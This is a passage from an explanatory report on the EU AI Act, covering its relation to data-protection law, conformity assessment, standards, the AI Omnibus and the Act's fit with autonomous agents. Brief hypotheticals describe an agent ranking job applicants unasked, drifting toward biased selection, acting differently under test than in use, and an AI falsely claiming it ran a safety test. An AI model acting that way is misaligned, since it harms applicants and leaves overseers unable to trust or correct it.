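The questionnaire is much less likely to reveal a problem inside the model. The council knows what the provider has told it, and Article 27 does not require it to run its own tests. If the model behaved well in the provider's tests but differently in ordinary use, the council would probably repeat the provider's reassuring description. The council must update its answers if it thinks something has changed, but it may not notice that a software update has given the model new abilities. The assessment also starts from the intended purpose, so the council has little reason to ask what else the model could do.

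Article 27 exempts one category of high-risk system, AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has the same exception. The exception is sensible because a system that balances a power grid makes no decisions about individuals to explain, and other requirements for high-risk systems still apply. But the two provisions most similar to data-protection law therefore do not apply where a failing AI system could harm many people at once without using any personal data.

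Human rights bodies worry instead that deployers will treat the assessment as paperwork. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to consult the public on the template, publish guidance and make clear that the assessment's main purpose is to prevent violations. The Commission has now held the consultation and started on the guidance. ENNHRI also wanted the people carrying out assessments to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. Article 27 doesn't require this, and a simpler form won't give them that expertise.

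### What the legislators did not copy

The AI Act did not adopt the GDPR's most basic rule, which is that nobody may process personal data without one of six lawful grounds, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Under the AI Act, a company may sell or use an AI system without giving a reason, unless the Act bans that use or attaches conditions to it. According to its preamble, the Act does not generally provide a lawful ground for processing personal data either, so a provider can meet every requirement of the Act and still break the GDPR.

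One exception in the AI Act loosens data protection to protect people from discrimination. To check whether recruitment software disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin, a developer may need to know the ethnicity of the people in its test data, but the GDPR generally prohibits the use of such sensitive information. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits and may unfairly exclude certain groups.

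The legislators also left out most of the GDPR's individual rights. The AI Act gives people a right to complain and a right to an explanation under Article 86, but it has no general equivalent of the GDPR's rights to access, correction, erasure and objection.

The laws also differ in scope. The GDPR is technology-neutral, so it applies to a spreadsheet or an organised paper file as well as to a neural network. The AI Act applies only to what it defines as AI, and its preamble excludes software that simply follows rules written by people. If a council uses a hand-written spreadsheet formula to deduct points from every claimant born abroad, the GDPR and discrimination law apply, but the AI Act probably does not.

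The Act's reliance on intended purpose probably didn't come from data-protection law. EU law on medical devices was using the term "intended purpose" in 1993, two years before the EU's first general data-protection law. The GDPR also uses purpose differently. It requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes and limits their use of it for others, while the AI Act uses the provider's stated purpose to decide which requirements a system must meet.

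### Data-protection authorities and ChatGPT

Data-protection authorities were the first in Europe to take action against a general-purpose model, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no lawful ground for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

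The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had published more information, added an age check and created a form that let Europeans, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI also offered to delete false information about people but said that correcting it was technically impossible at the time.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the penalty in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The temporary order therefore changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the fine did. The Garante had issued that order within four months of ChatGPT's release, without needing a new law or a definition of a general-purpose model.

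Other authorities were asking similar questions, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board answered some of them in an opinion on AI models that the Irish authority had requested. The board rejected some developers' argument that a trained model never contains personal data because it contains only numbers. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data in its training set or obtain it through ordinary questions. Authorities must check this case by case.

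The board accepted that developers can sometimes train models on personal data without consent, by relying on a legitimate interest. They must show that they need the data and that their interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. That balance depends partly on whether those people could reasonably have expected their posts to end up in a training set. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, later use of the model may also be unlawful, unless the model is truly anonymous. In serious cases an authority could order the developer to delete the model itself.

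These powers show that data-protection law can apply to a model as well as its applications, which is evidence that people trained in that law could have thought of regulating models. But the powers apply only where personal data is involved. An authority can act if a model outputs a private person's phone number, but not merely because the same model can write software that would shut down a power station.

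The GDPR similarly covers only some false output. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer of two of his own children, mixing the invention with correct details about his family. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so he had a legal argument. If an AI system falsely told an engineer that it had run a safety test, the engineer would have no such argument, because the false statement would not be about a person.

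## How does the Act protect rights through product-safety rules?

The AI Act protects a job applicant mainly by regulating the company that makes the recruitment software. By the time she applies, that company should have checked the software for discrimination, reduced any it found and documented its work. She benefits even if she never learns that the employer used software to read her CV.

### A CV-screening system, step by step

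Suppose a company in Dublin develops software that reads CVs, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The company plans to start selling the software in January 2028, a month after the main duties for such systems begin to apply.

The company must first classify its software. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance or behaviour. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the Dublin company can't use the exemption. Companies that do use it decide for themselves that their system qualifies, write down their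 reasons and register the system in an EU database.

Risk management comes next and continues for as long as the software is in use. The company's engineers list the foreseeable ways the software could harm applicants. It might mark people down for a gap in employment, which would disadvantage many mothers, or for a degree from an unfamiliar foreign university. The engineers change the design where they can and warn customers about the remaining risks. They also test the software against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand. The company must then judge the remaining risk "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit for this.

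The data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Even accurate data can have this effect. If an employer's records show that it promoted few women, software trained on them may rate female applicants lower.

The company then describes the design, data and tests in a technical file, which it keeps for ten years. The software must log events automatically so that someone can trace a fault later. Recruiters receive instructions that cover the software's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Market surveillance authorities can demand the whole file, but applicants can't, and the public sees only a short entry in the EU database.

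Human oversight also involves the employer. The law scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the 2021 proposal required employers only to follow the provider's instructions on oversight. A leaked earlier draft went further and would have protected staff who chose to ignore the system's output. The final Act requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

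Before the sale, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It checks its quality management, technical file and monitoring plan against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE marking, which can be digital, and registers the software. The company can then sell the software in all 27 member states, but it must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software.

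After the sale, the company collects data on how the software performs. If it finds that the software breaches the Act because it scores older applicants lower for no good reason, the company must fix, disable or withdraw the software and inform its customers. It must also report serious incidents, which include certain breaches of fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority can investigate and order the software off the market. It can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights.

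### Why the Commission chose this method

The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law, but it does not give the EU new powers. The treaties allow laws against discrimination, but for most grounds, such as ethnic origin, age or disability, every government must agree. Laws based on Article 114, the internal-market article, need only a qualified majority of governments and the Parliament's approval.

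A law based on that article must genuinely help trade between member states. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising partly because it covered advertising on items such as café parasols and ashtrays, where a ban did nothing for trade. A general law on fair treatment by computers might have met the same objection, but requirements for software that companies sell across borders fit the article easily.

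Common rules of this kind limit what national governments can do. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the proposal could stop member states from restricting the sale of any AI system, including the many for which it set no requirements. The final Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. It is not obvious whether a job applicant counts as a worker for this purpose.

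The New Legislative Framework was also ready to use. Makers of medical devices and machines already followed it, and every member state had authorities to enforce it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a model for product laws. Under that decision, the manufacturer is "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure" because it knows the design. By contrast, a public authority in the EU assesses each medicine before companies can sell it. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission defended self-assessment for most listed uses by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop.

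### Almada and Petit on the two traditions

In *The EU AI Act*, the legal scholars Almada and Petit (2025) argue that this combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. Product-safety law deals with a whole line of products, before anyone has suffered harm, and accepts that some risk will remain. A kettle can be legally safe even if one in ten million gives someone a shock. Fundamental-rights law usually deals with what happened to a particular person. An employer can't defend its discrimination against one applicant by showing that it treated 9,999 others fairly.

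Almada and Petit examine the Act through three themes from research on law and technology. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. To address it, the Act keeps its requirements general, leaves the details to technical standards and lets the Commission add new high-risk uses. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight listed areas, and the standards can fall behind too. Courts can apply an old right to a new technology without waiting for an amendment, though a case may take years.

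The regulatory lens is the idea that lawmakers notice some features of a technology and miss others, depending on the legal category they put it in. If they think of recruitment software as a product, they look for faults in its design and are less likely to ask whether the employer should be ranking people by a score at all. An earlier version of the paper, Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* (2022), called this second theme "a mismatch between means and ends". That phrase describes the problem more directly, because the Act uses product-safety tools to protect rights.

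Organisations tend to keep working the way they were set up to, a tendency called institutional path dependence. Europe's standards bodies and many of its market surveillance authorities have decades of experience with lifts and toys but much less with discrimination. An inspector with that background may check carefully that the Dublin company's file is complete but miss a weak argument in it about fairness. Member states can reduce this problem by giving the job to an authority that knows about rights, or by hiring people who do.

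Almada and Petit warn about what may go wrong, but nobody can test their argument yet because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. If their argument is right, product-safety law has gaps of its own, so data-protection thinking cannot be the only explanation for what the Act misses.

### Tolerances for machines and for discrimination

Product standards can set measurable limits for physical hazards, but there is no measure of discrimination that everyone accepts. For example, a standard can limit the gap in a machine's safety guard to a few millimetres so that a finger won't fit through it. Any inspector can measure the gap, and finger sizes vary little between countries.

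Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs that require an engineering degree. Only 300 of the men and 200 of the women have one, and the software can shortlist 150 people. There are at least two ways to treat the sexes equally:

| Method | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Chance for a qualified man | Chance for a qualified woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every qualified applicant | 90 | 60 | 30% | 30% |
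| Same number from each sex | 75 | 75 | 25% | 37.5% |

With these numbers, no software can satisfy both ideas of equality while shortlisting only qualified people. A standards committee could choose one, but it would be settling a political and legal argument.

A fixed tolerance would not solve this either. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the first method in the table, the software shortlists 6% of all the women and 9% of all the men. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, so it fails that test.

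EU law has no such ratio. A court asks whether a requirement puts one group at a particular disadvantage and, if it does, whether the employer has a legitimate aim and pursues it by appropriate and necessary means. An employer could probably justify requiring an engineering degree for someone who designs bridges, but perhaps not for someone who sells office furniture. The same shortlist could therefore be lawful for one job and unlawful for another, and the Dublin company won't know every job its customers will advertise.

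Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that even technical safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk to accept when the evidence is uncertain. But people who disagree about how safe a machine guard should be can usually agree on what an injury is, whereas there may be no such agreement on what to count when judging whether hiring is fair.

A standard can still specify which groups a company should compare, how many test CVs it needs and what it must record. This would make a bad result harder to hide, although someone would have to decide whether the result was acceptable.

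### Who writes the standards and who checks the product

CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering) are private organisations that write most of the standards for the AI Act. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission requests it and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply. Toy makers already work this way, with separate standards for trampolines and children's chemistry sets.

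Companies can ignore the standards and interpret the Act themselves. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider this freedom largely theoretical, because following a standard is cheaper and legally safer. They conclude that standardisation is "arguably where the real rule-making" will happen, and see several problems with that. Consumer groups and the people affected by AI rarely have the money or experience to take part in technical committees. The European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard. The EU's courts have long limited how far the Commission may hand its powers to private bodies, so standards that decide questions about fundamental rights could face a legal challenge.

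Events since 2021 have supported parts of this criticism and weakened others. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members it had identified on the AI standards committee represented companies or consultancies. However, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the first AI Act standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had also complained that each standard usually costs a few hundred euros. In a 2024 case about toy standards, the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in access to harmonised standards could override the standards bodies' commercial interests.

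Their criticism of self-assessment applies to the Dublin company, which would lose money if it found its own software unacceptable. They noted that only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, might need assessment by a notified body, and that even those could avoid it once harmonised standards existed. The final Act works in much the same way.

Outside assessment is no guarantee, however. Companies usually choose and pay their notified body, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the public knows little about what these bodies do. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of the French company PIP, whose breast implants were found in 2010 to contain industrial silicone. An assessor of recruitment software would face the same disagreement about what fairness means, though an independent one would at least have less reason to choose the definition that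 makes the product look best.

### The state of the standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data and human oversight. It wanted the standards by April 2025, but the CEN-CENELEC committee missed the deadline.

The two organisations then shortened their procedure. Normally, national members comment on a draft in a stage called the enquiry and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets them skip the vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a consumer group's valid objection might not change the version that companies use first.

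The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026. They announced its publication at the end of July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must check that a standard accurately reflects the Act before the standard can give companies the legal presumption. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the *Official Journal* reference on 19 October 2026.

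The standard mainly helps companies with Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality management system, according to the Estonian standards body EVS. The Dublin company could use it to show that it has procedures for testing software, keeping records and handling complaints, but this would not prove that its shortlists are fair. The risk management standard, which matters more for fairness, was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for enquiry.

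In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also criticised the process and called on the Commission to make it more transparent. According to the Ombudsman's background material, the complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the AI committee.

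### The AI Omnibus

The late standards led the EU to delay the law itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, usually called the AI Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

Article 1(40) of the European Union's amending law sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed starting earlier if the standards were ready, and by these dates at the latest. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but will not change if the standards are ready early.

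The law's preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and national authorities. That explanation is believable, since companies had no harmonised standard to follow in July 2026. But it also supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument, because legislators would not have needed to postpone binding duties for lack of voluntary standards if companies could easily comply without those standards.

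The Omnibus changed more than the dates:

| Subject | 2024 Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery with AI | Most high-risk rules applied directly | The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AI in other regulated products | The Act's requirements applied alongside the product's own rules | The Commission can limit the Act's requirements where those rules protect people at least as well |
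| Safety components | Broader definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Smaller companies | Simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized firms | Some of this relief extends to somewhat larger firms |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level, as far as they could | Companies must take measures to support it |
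| Monitoring after sale | The Commission was to set a binding template for the plan | The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 |

Most of these changes reduce work for companies without removing the core requirements. The delay probably matters more to applicants, partly because of an exemption for systems already on sale. If the Dublin company launched in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would have to comply only after a significant design change, or by August 2030 if it intended the software for public authorities. Software makers update their products often, so many would lose this exemption quickly, but the Omnibus does not specify which updates count as significant.

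The delay also makes the right to an explanation uncertain. The Omnibus postpones the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the duties for them, but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. An applicant who asked for an explanation today could point to that date, but the employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

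### Remedies for a rejected applicant

Rights advocates argue that the Act gives people affected by AI too few ways to defend themselves. A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take her complaint into account when it plans its work, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her case or to compensation. Under the GDPR, she can take a data-protection authority to court for failing to handle her complaint, and she can claim damages from a company that misused her data.

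Advocates also object to the exceptions. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Most private employers do not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. Uuk reports that civil-society groups were still pressing EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement of the Act.

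In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

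The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills little of this gap for job applicants. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a patient injured by a faulty AI system in a surgical robot may get compensation from its manufacturer. Discrimination alone does not give them a claim, so an applicant whom biased software unfairly rejects would need to use a different law.

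She can sue the employer under EU equality law. If she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, but those facts are hard for her to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born software specialist whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that Meister had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that its refusal to tell her anything could count as evidence against it. The withdrawn directive would have helped most with claims against the software's maker, which equality law usually does not cover.

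Defenders of the Act can reply that individual remedies work badly for this kind of harm. Most rejected applicants never suspect the software, and few of those who do will go to court over one job. The European Commission makes a similar case for the Act, saying that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, so it is hard to tell whether a hiring decision was unfair. If the Dublin company finds and corrects a bias before selling its software, it protects thousands of applicants who would never have sued. The Act also leaves the GDPR and equality law in place, so applicants keep their existing rights.

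This is a good argument for checks before sale, but not for weak remedies afterwards, because the EU could have both checks and strong remedies. The argument also depends on the company looking hard for problems that would cost it money to find. The possibility of paying damages would give the company another reason to look.

The two approaches could support each other through national bodies that enforce equality law. Under Article 77, such a body can obtain the Dublin company's test results if it needs them for its work, which no applicant could do alone. The Omnibus now routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay. But the body must keep confidential information secret, so it may learn that the software is biased and not be free to give the applicant the evidence.

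## Why do autonomous AI systems fit poorly into rules based on intended purpose?

Most of the AI Act's requirements for an AI system depend on what its provider says the system is for. This works well for the CV-screening software from Dublin, which does one job, but less well for agents. An agent is an AI system that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out, taking most steps without asking anyone. An agent sold for general office work can do hundreds of jobs, and its provider can't know in advance which ones a customer will choose.

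### How intended purpose decides the risk class

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the circumstances in which it expects people to use the system, as set out in its instructions, advertising, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. The definition does not include what customers actually do with the system.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the concept of intended purpose is common to laws under the New Legislative Framework, so the difficulties it causes for agents come from product-safety law.

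The provider must decide whether its system is high-risk under Article 6 before placing it on the market. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, that depends only on the system's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Recruitment software is still high-risk if a human reviewer is added, and by the same logic, a high degree of autonomy does not make a system high-risk.

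The exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk covers narrow procedural tasks and preparation for someone else's assessment. In the draft, the European Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database and one that schedules interviews, but not one that ranks applicants. The Commission would judge an agent's linked actions together, so a provider couldn't split a recruitment agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler and claim the exemption for the reader and the scheduler.

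The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might use the Dublin software to decide which existing staff to dismiss. The provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse in its risk management. But foreseeable misuse alone does not make a system high-risk, and the Act does not require providers of systems that are not high-risk to look for misuse.

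### An office agent from morning to afternoon

Suppose a French company sells an office agent built on another company's general-purpose model. A German furniture manufacturer subscribes in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, and gives the agent access to its email, files and internal software. One morning, an engineer asks the agent for a program that matches deliveries to invoices, and the agent writes, tests and installs it. That afternoon, the HR manager asks the agent to rank 400 applicants for a warehouse job.

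Writing office software is not a listed high-risk use, so an agent sold only for that purpose would not be high-risk, even if it could delete the manufacturer's entire customer database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that build agents, compares different kinds of agent. A coding agent mainly faces the Act's transparency duties, plus the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into digital products. A recruitment agent faces the full high-risk requirements, although the technology inside may be identical.

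Ranking applicants is a listed use, and the exemption is unavailable because ranking people involves profiling them. But the agent does not simply change class after lunch. The Paris company had to classify it before the sale, so the answer depends on how it presented the product:

| How the Paris company presents the agent | Class | Provider for the ranking | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk all day, even while it writes code | The Paris company | The Paris company must meet all the high-risk requirements; the manufacturer must oversee the agent and inform applicants |
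| Terms of service exclude recruitment, but advertisements show a recruiter using the agent | High-risk all day | The Paris company | The same |
| All materials consistently exclude recruitment and the other listed uses | Not high-risk as sold, but high-risk if the manufacturer changes its purpose to recruitment | Probably the manufacturer | The manufacturer has the duties of both provider and deployer |

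Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system marketed as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

This matters well beyond specialist agents. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by describing its agent's purpose differently, and welcomes the draft guidelines' "much-needed clarity". The European Partnership for Democracy, in its analysis *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), found the draft's scope much broader than expected and anticipated the final version by the end of 2026. The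 guidelines will not bind the Court of Justice, which could read the definition more literally.

If the Paris company excludes recruitment everywhere, the furniture manufacturer could become the provider under Article 25. This happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The manufacturer would then need a risk management process, a technical file and a conformity assessment for software it did not write, because its HR manager made one request.

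Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and share the necessary information. It lifts this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Paris company's exclusion could therefore both keep the agent out of the high-risk class and let the company withhold its documentation. The manufacturer would have to document a system it can't inspect, so it would probably either stop using the agent for recruitment, which is the purpose of the exclusion, or break the law without noticing.

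### Who changed the purpose?

Typing a request may not change a system's intended purpose, because the definition depends on the Paris company's materials, which did not change between the morning and the afternoon. A lawyer could argue that the manufacturer has misused the agent without changing its purpose. If a court agreed, nobody would have a provider's duties for the ranking of the 400 applicants. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that could settle this.

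*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for agents, discusses an almost identical case and assigns the duties to the agent's provider. It relies on the Commission's statement that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. But that statement concerns whether a human reviewer takes a system out of the high-risk class and doesn't address customers who find new uses for it. The conclusion is still right for an agent marketed for everything, because the draft guidelines treat recruitment as part of such an agent's purpose from the start.

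The case is harder if the agent chooses the listed use itself. Suppose the HR manager writes only, "Help me fill the warehouse job by Friday." The agent might post an advertisement, collect the replies, and rank them because ranking is a sensible next step. The Paris company excluded ranking, and the manager never asked for it. The manufacturer is still responsible for using the agent, but it has not changed the agent's purpose in any ordinary sense.

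*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw", because agents pursue goals in new ways that nobody programmed. The warehouse example supports this criticism, since a provider can describe the goals it wants customers to set but can't list every step an agent might take to reach them.

The paper also argues, less convincingly, that the division between provider and deployer collapses when a company builds its own agent from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. If the furniture manufacturer did this and used the agent under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer under the Act's ordinary definitions. It might struggle to meet a provider's duties for a model it knows little about, but it would clearly be responsible for them.

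### Human oversight of single recommendations

Once an agent is high-risk, its provider must meet Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand the agent, interpret its output correctly, notice when something is going wrong, and override or stop it while it is in use. The provider can build some of these oversight measures into the product and leave others to the deployer, who must appoint competent people to carry them out.

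This suits a recruiter who uses the Dublin software. She sees an applicant's score, reads the CV, and can disagree with the score. Nothing happens to the applicant until she acts. The Act's strictest oversight rule follows the same pattern. If a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, reports a match, two competent people must usually confirm it separately before anyone acts on it.

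Like the GDPR's Article 22, Article 14 works best when there is one decision to look at and time to look at it.

### Oversight of thousands of actions

An agent may take thousands of actions, many with immediate effects. Suppose the Hamburg agent takes ten actions for each of the 400 applicants, such as opening the CV, looking up a former employer, updating a database and sending an email. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each of these 4,000 actions would need more than 33 hours, probably longer than ranking the applicants without the agent. If she checked only the final ranking, the agent might already have sent the rejections.

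More capable agents can do more work between checks. Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, indicate that public models are rapidly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

AI research differs from judging applicants, so these results don't show how well an agent would rank them. But if an agent can do more before anyone looks at its work, the person overseeing it has more to check.

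Agents that direct other agents make this harder. The Hamburg agent might divide the applications among four others and combine their results. If one of the four ignored foreign qualifications, the HR manager would see a single list with the mistake hidden in it. Nannini and colleagues found a similar gap in ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight, which assumes that a single system presents separate outputs to a reviewer. They also cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

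Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, however. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and they need only be appropriate and proportionate. Nannini and colleagues suggest choosing the type of oversight according to the action. Reviewing a log afterwards may be enough when an agent sorts files, but it may not be when the agent sends an email, makes a payment or changes a live database, because those actions are hard to undo. For such actions they recommend asking a person first and pausing only the work that depends on the answer. The agent could then continue reading CVs while 30 rejection emails waited for approval.

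*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who only react to an agent's behaviour will reach their limits, and that much of the oversight should happen before the agent starts. In Hamburg, the HR manager would decide beforehand which criteria the agent may use, what it may send and when it must stop. She would then monitor its work, check the results and adjust the rules for the next vacancy. The provider would build the controls, and the manufacturer would organise their use under Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties.

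This is a plausible reading of Article 14, and a more realistic one than expecting someone to read 4,000 log entries. But rules set in advance cover only problems that someone has anticipated. For example, the manager may forbid the agent to consider age without realising that it can infer age from the year someone left school.

### Are the existing rules enough?

In an answer on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission says that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although agents are not a separate category. It considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. High-risk agents must meet the high-risk requirements, and transparency duties apply to agents that talk to people or generate content. An underlying model's autonomy can also help bring it under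 the rules for the most capable models.

The Commission calls these views "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies for agents. It has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security. It sounded more certain in September 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, but the spokesperson was answering a question about a proposed pause in developing advanced models, not about office software.

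The service-desk answer shows that agents are within the Act's scope, which few people dispute, but not that the Act assigns the right duties to the right company. The Hamburg agent is an AI system throughout the day, whichever company turns out to be its provider.

Nannini and colleagues also think that the Act addresses agents' risks in principle. They think lawmakers deliberately left "agent" undefined because they would have to keep updating a definition as the technology changed. They advise providers to start by listing all the external actions an agent can take, the data it can use, the systems it can reach and the people it can affect. From this list, the Paris company would quickly see that an agent with access to job applications may end up ranking them.

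However, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes after sale and the provider can't trace the changes. Suppose the Hamburg agent stores which applicants the HR manager rejected and gradually starts favouring people who live near the factory. The conformity assessment covered the agent as it was before this change. On this view, the law is sufficient in the sense that it keeps such agents off the market, at least for uses on the list.

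They also cite less confident assessments. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the technical standards being prepared "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In October 2025, the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, expressed similar doubts about existing oversight mechanisms.

### What guidance can fix

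The Commission could answer several of these questions in its guidelines on Article 25, without changing the Act. It could explain whether a single request changes a system's purpose, whether a customer is responsible for a listed use that the agent chose on its own, and when learned behaviour counts as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment.

The final guidelines on classification could make exclusions that exist only on paper less attractive. Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general-purpose agents either to exclude sensitive uses in both the contract and the software, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee. The Commission could treat an exclusion as more credible if the agent refuses to rank job applicants. A manager could still get around such a block by pasting the CVs into a spreadsheet and asking for the best rows. The Commission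 also can't go far beyond Article 3(12), which ties a system's purpose to what its provider has said about it.

Standards bodies could define what effective oversight of an agent means in practice, including which actions need advance approval and how many of the others a person should check. The standard on human oversight was still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

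### What would need a change in the law

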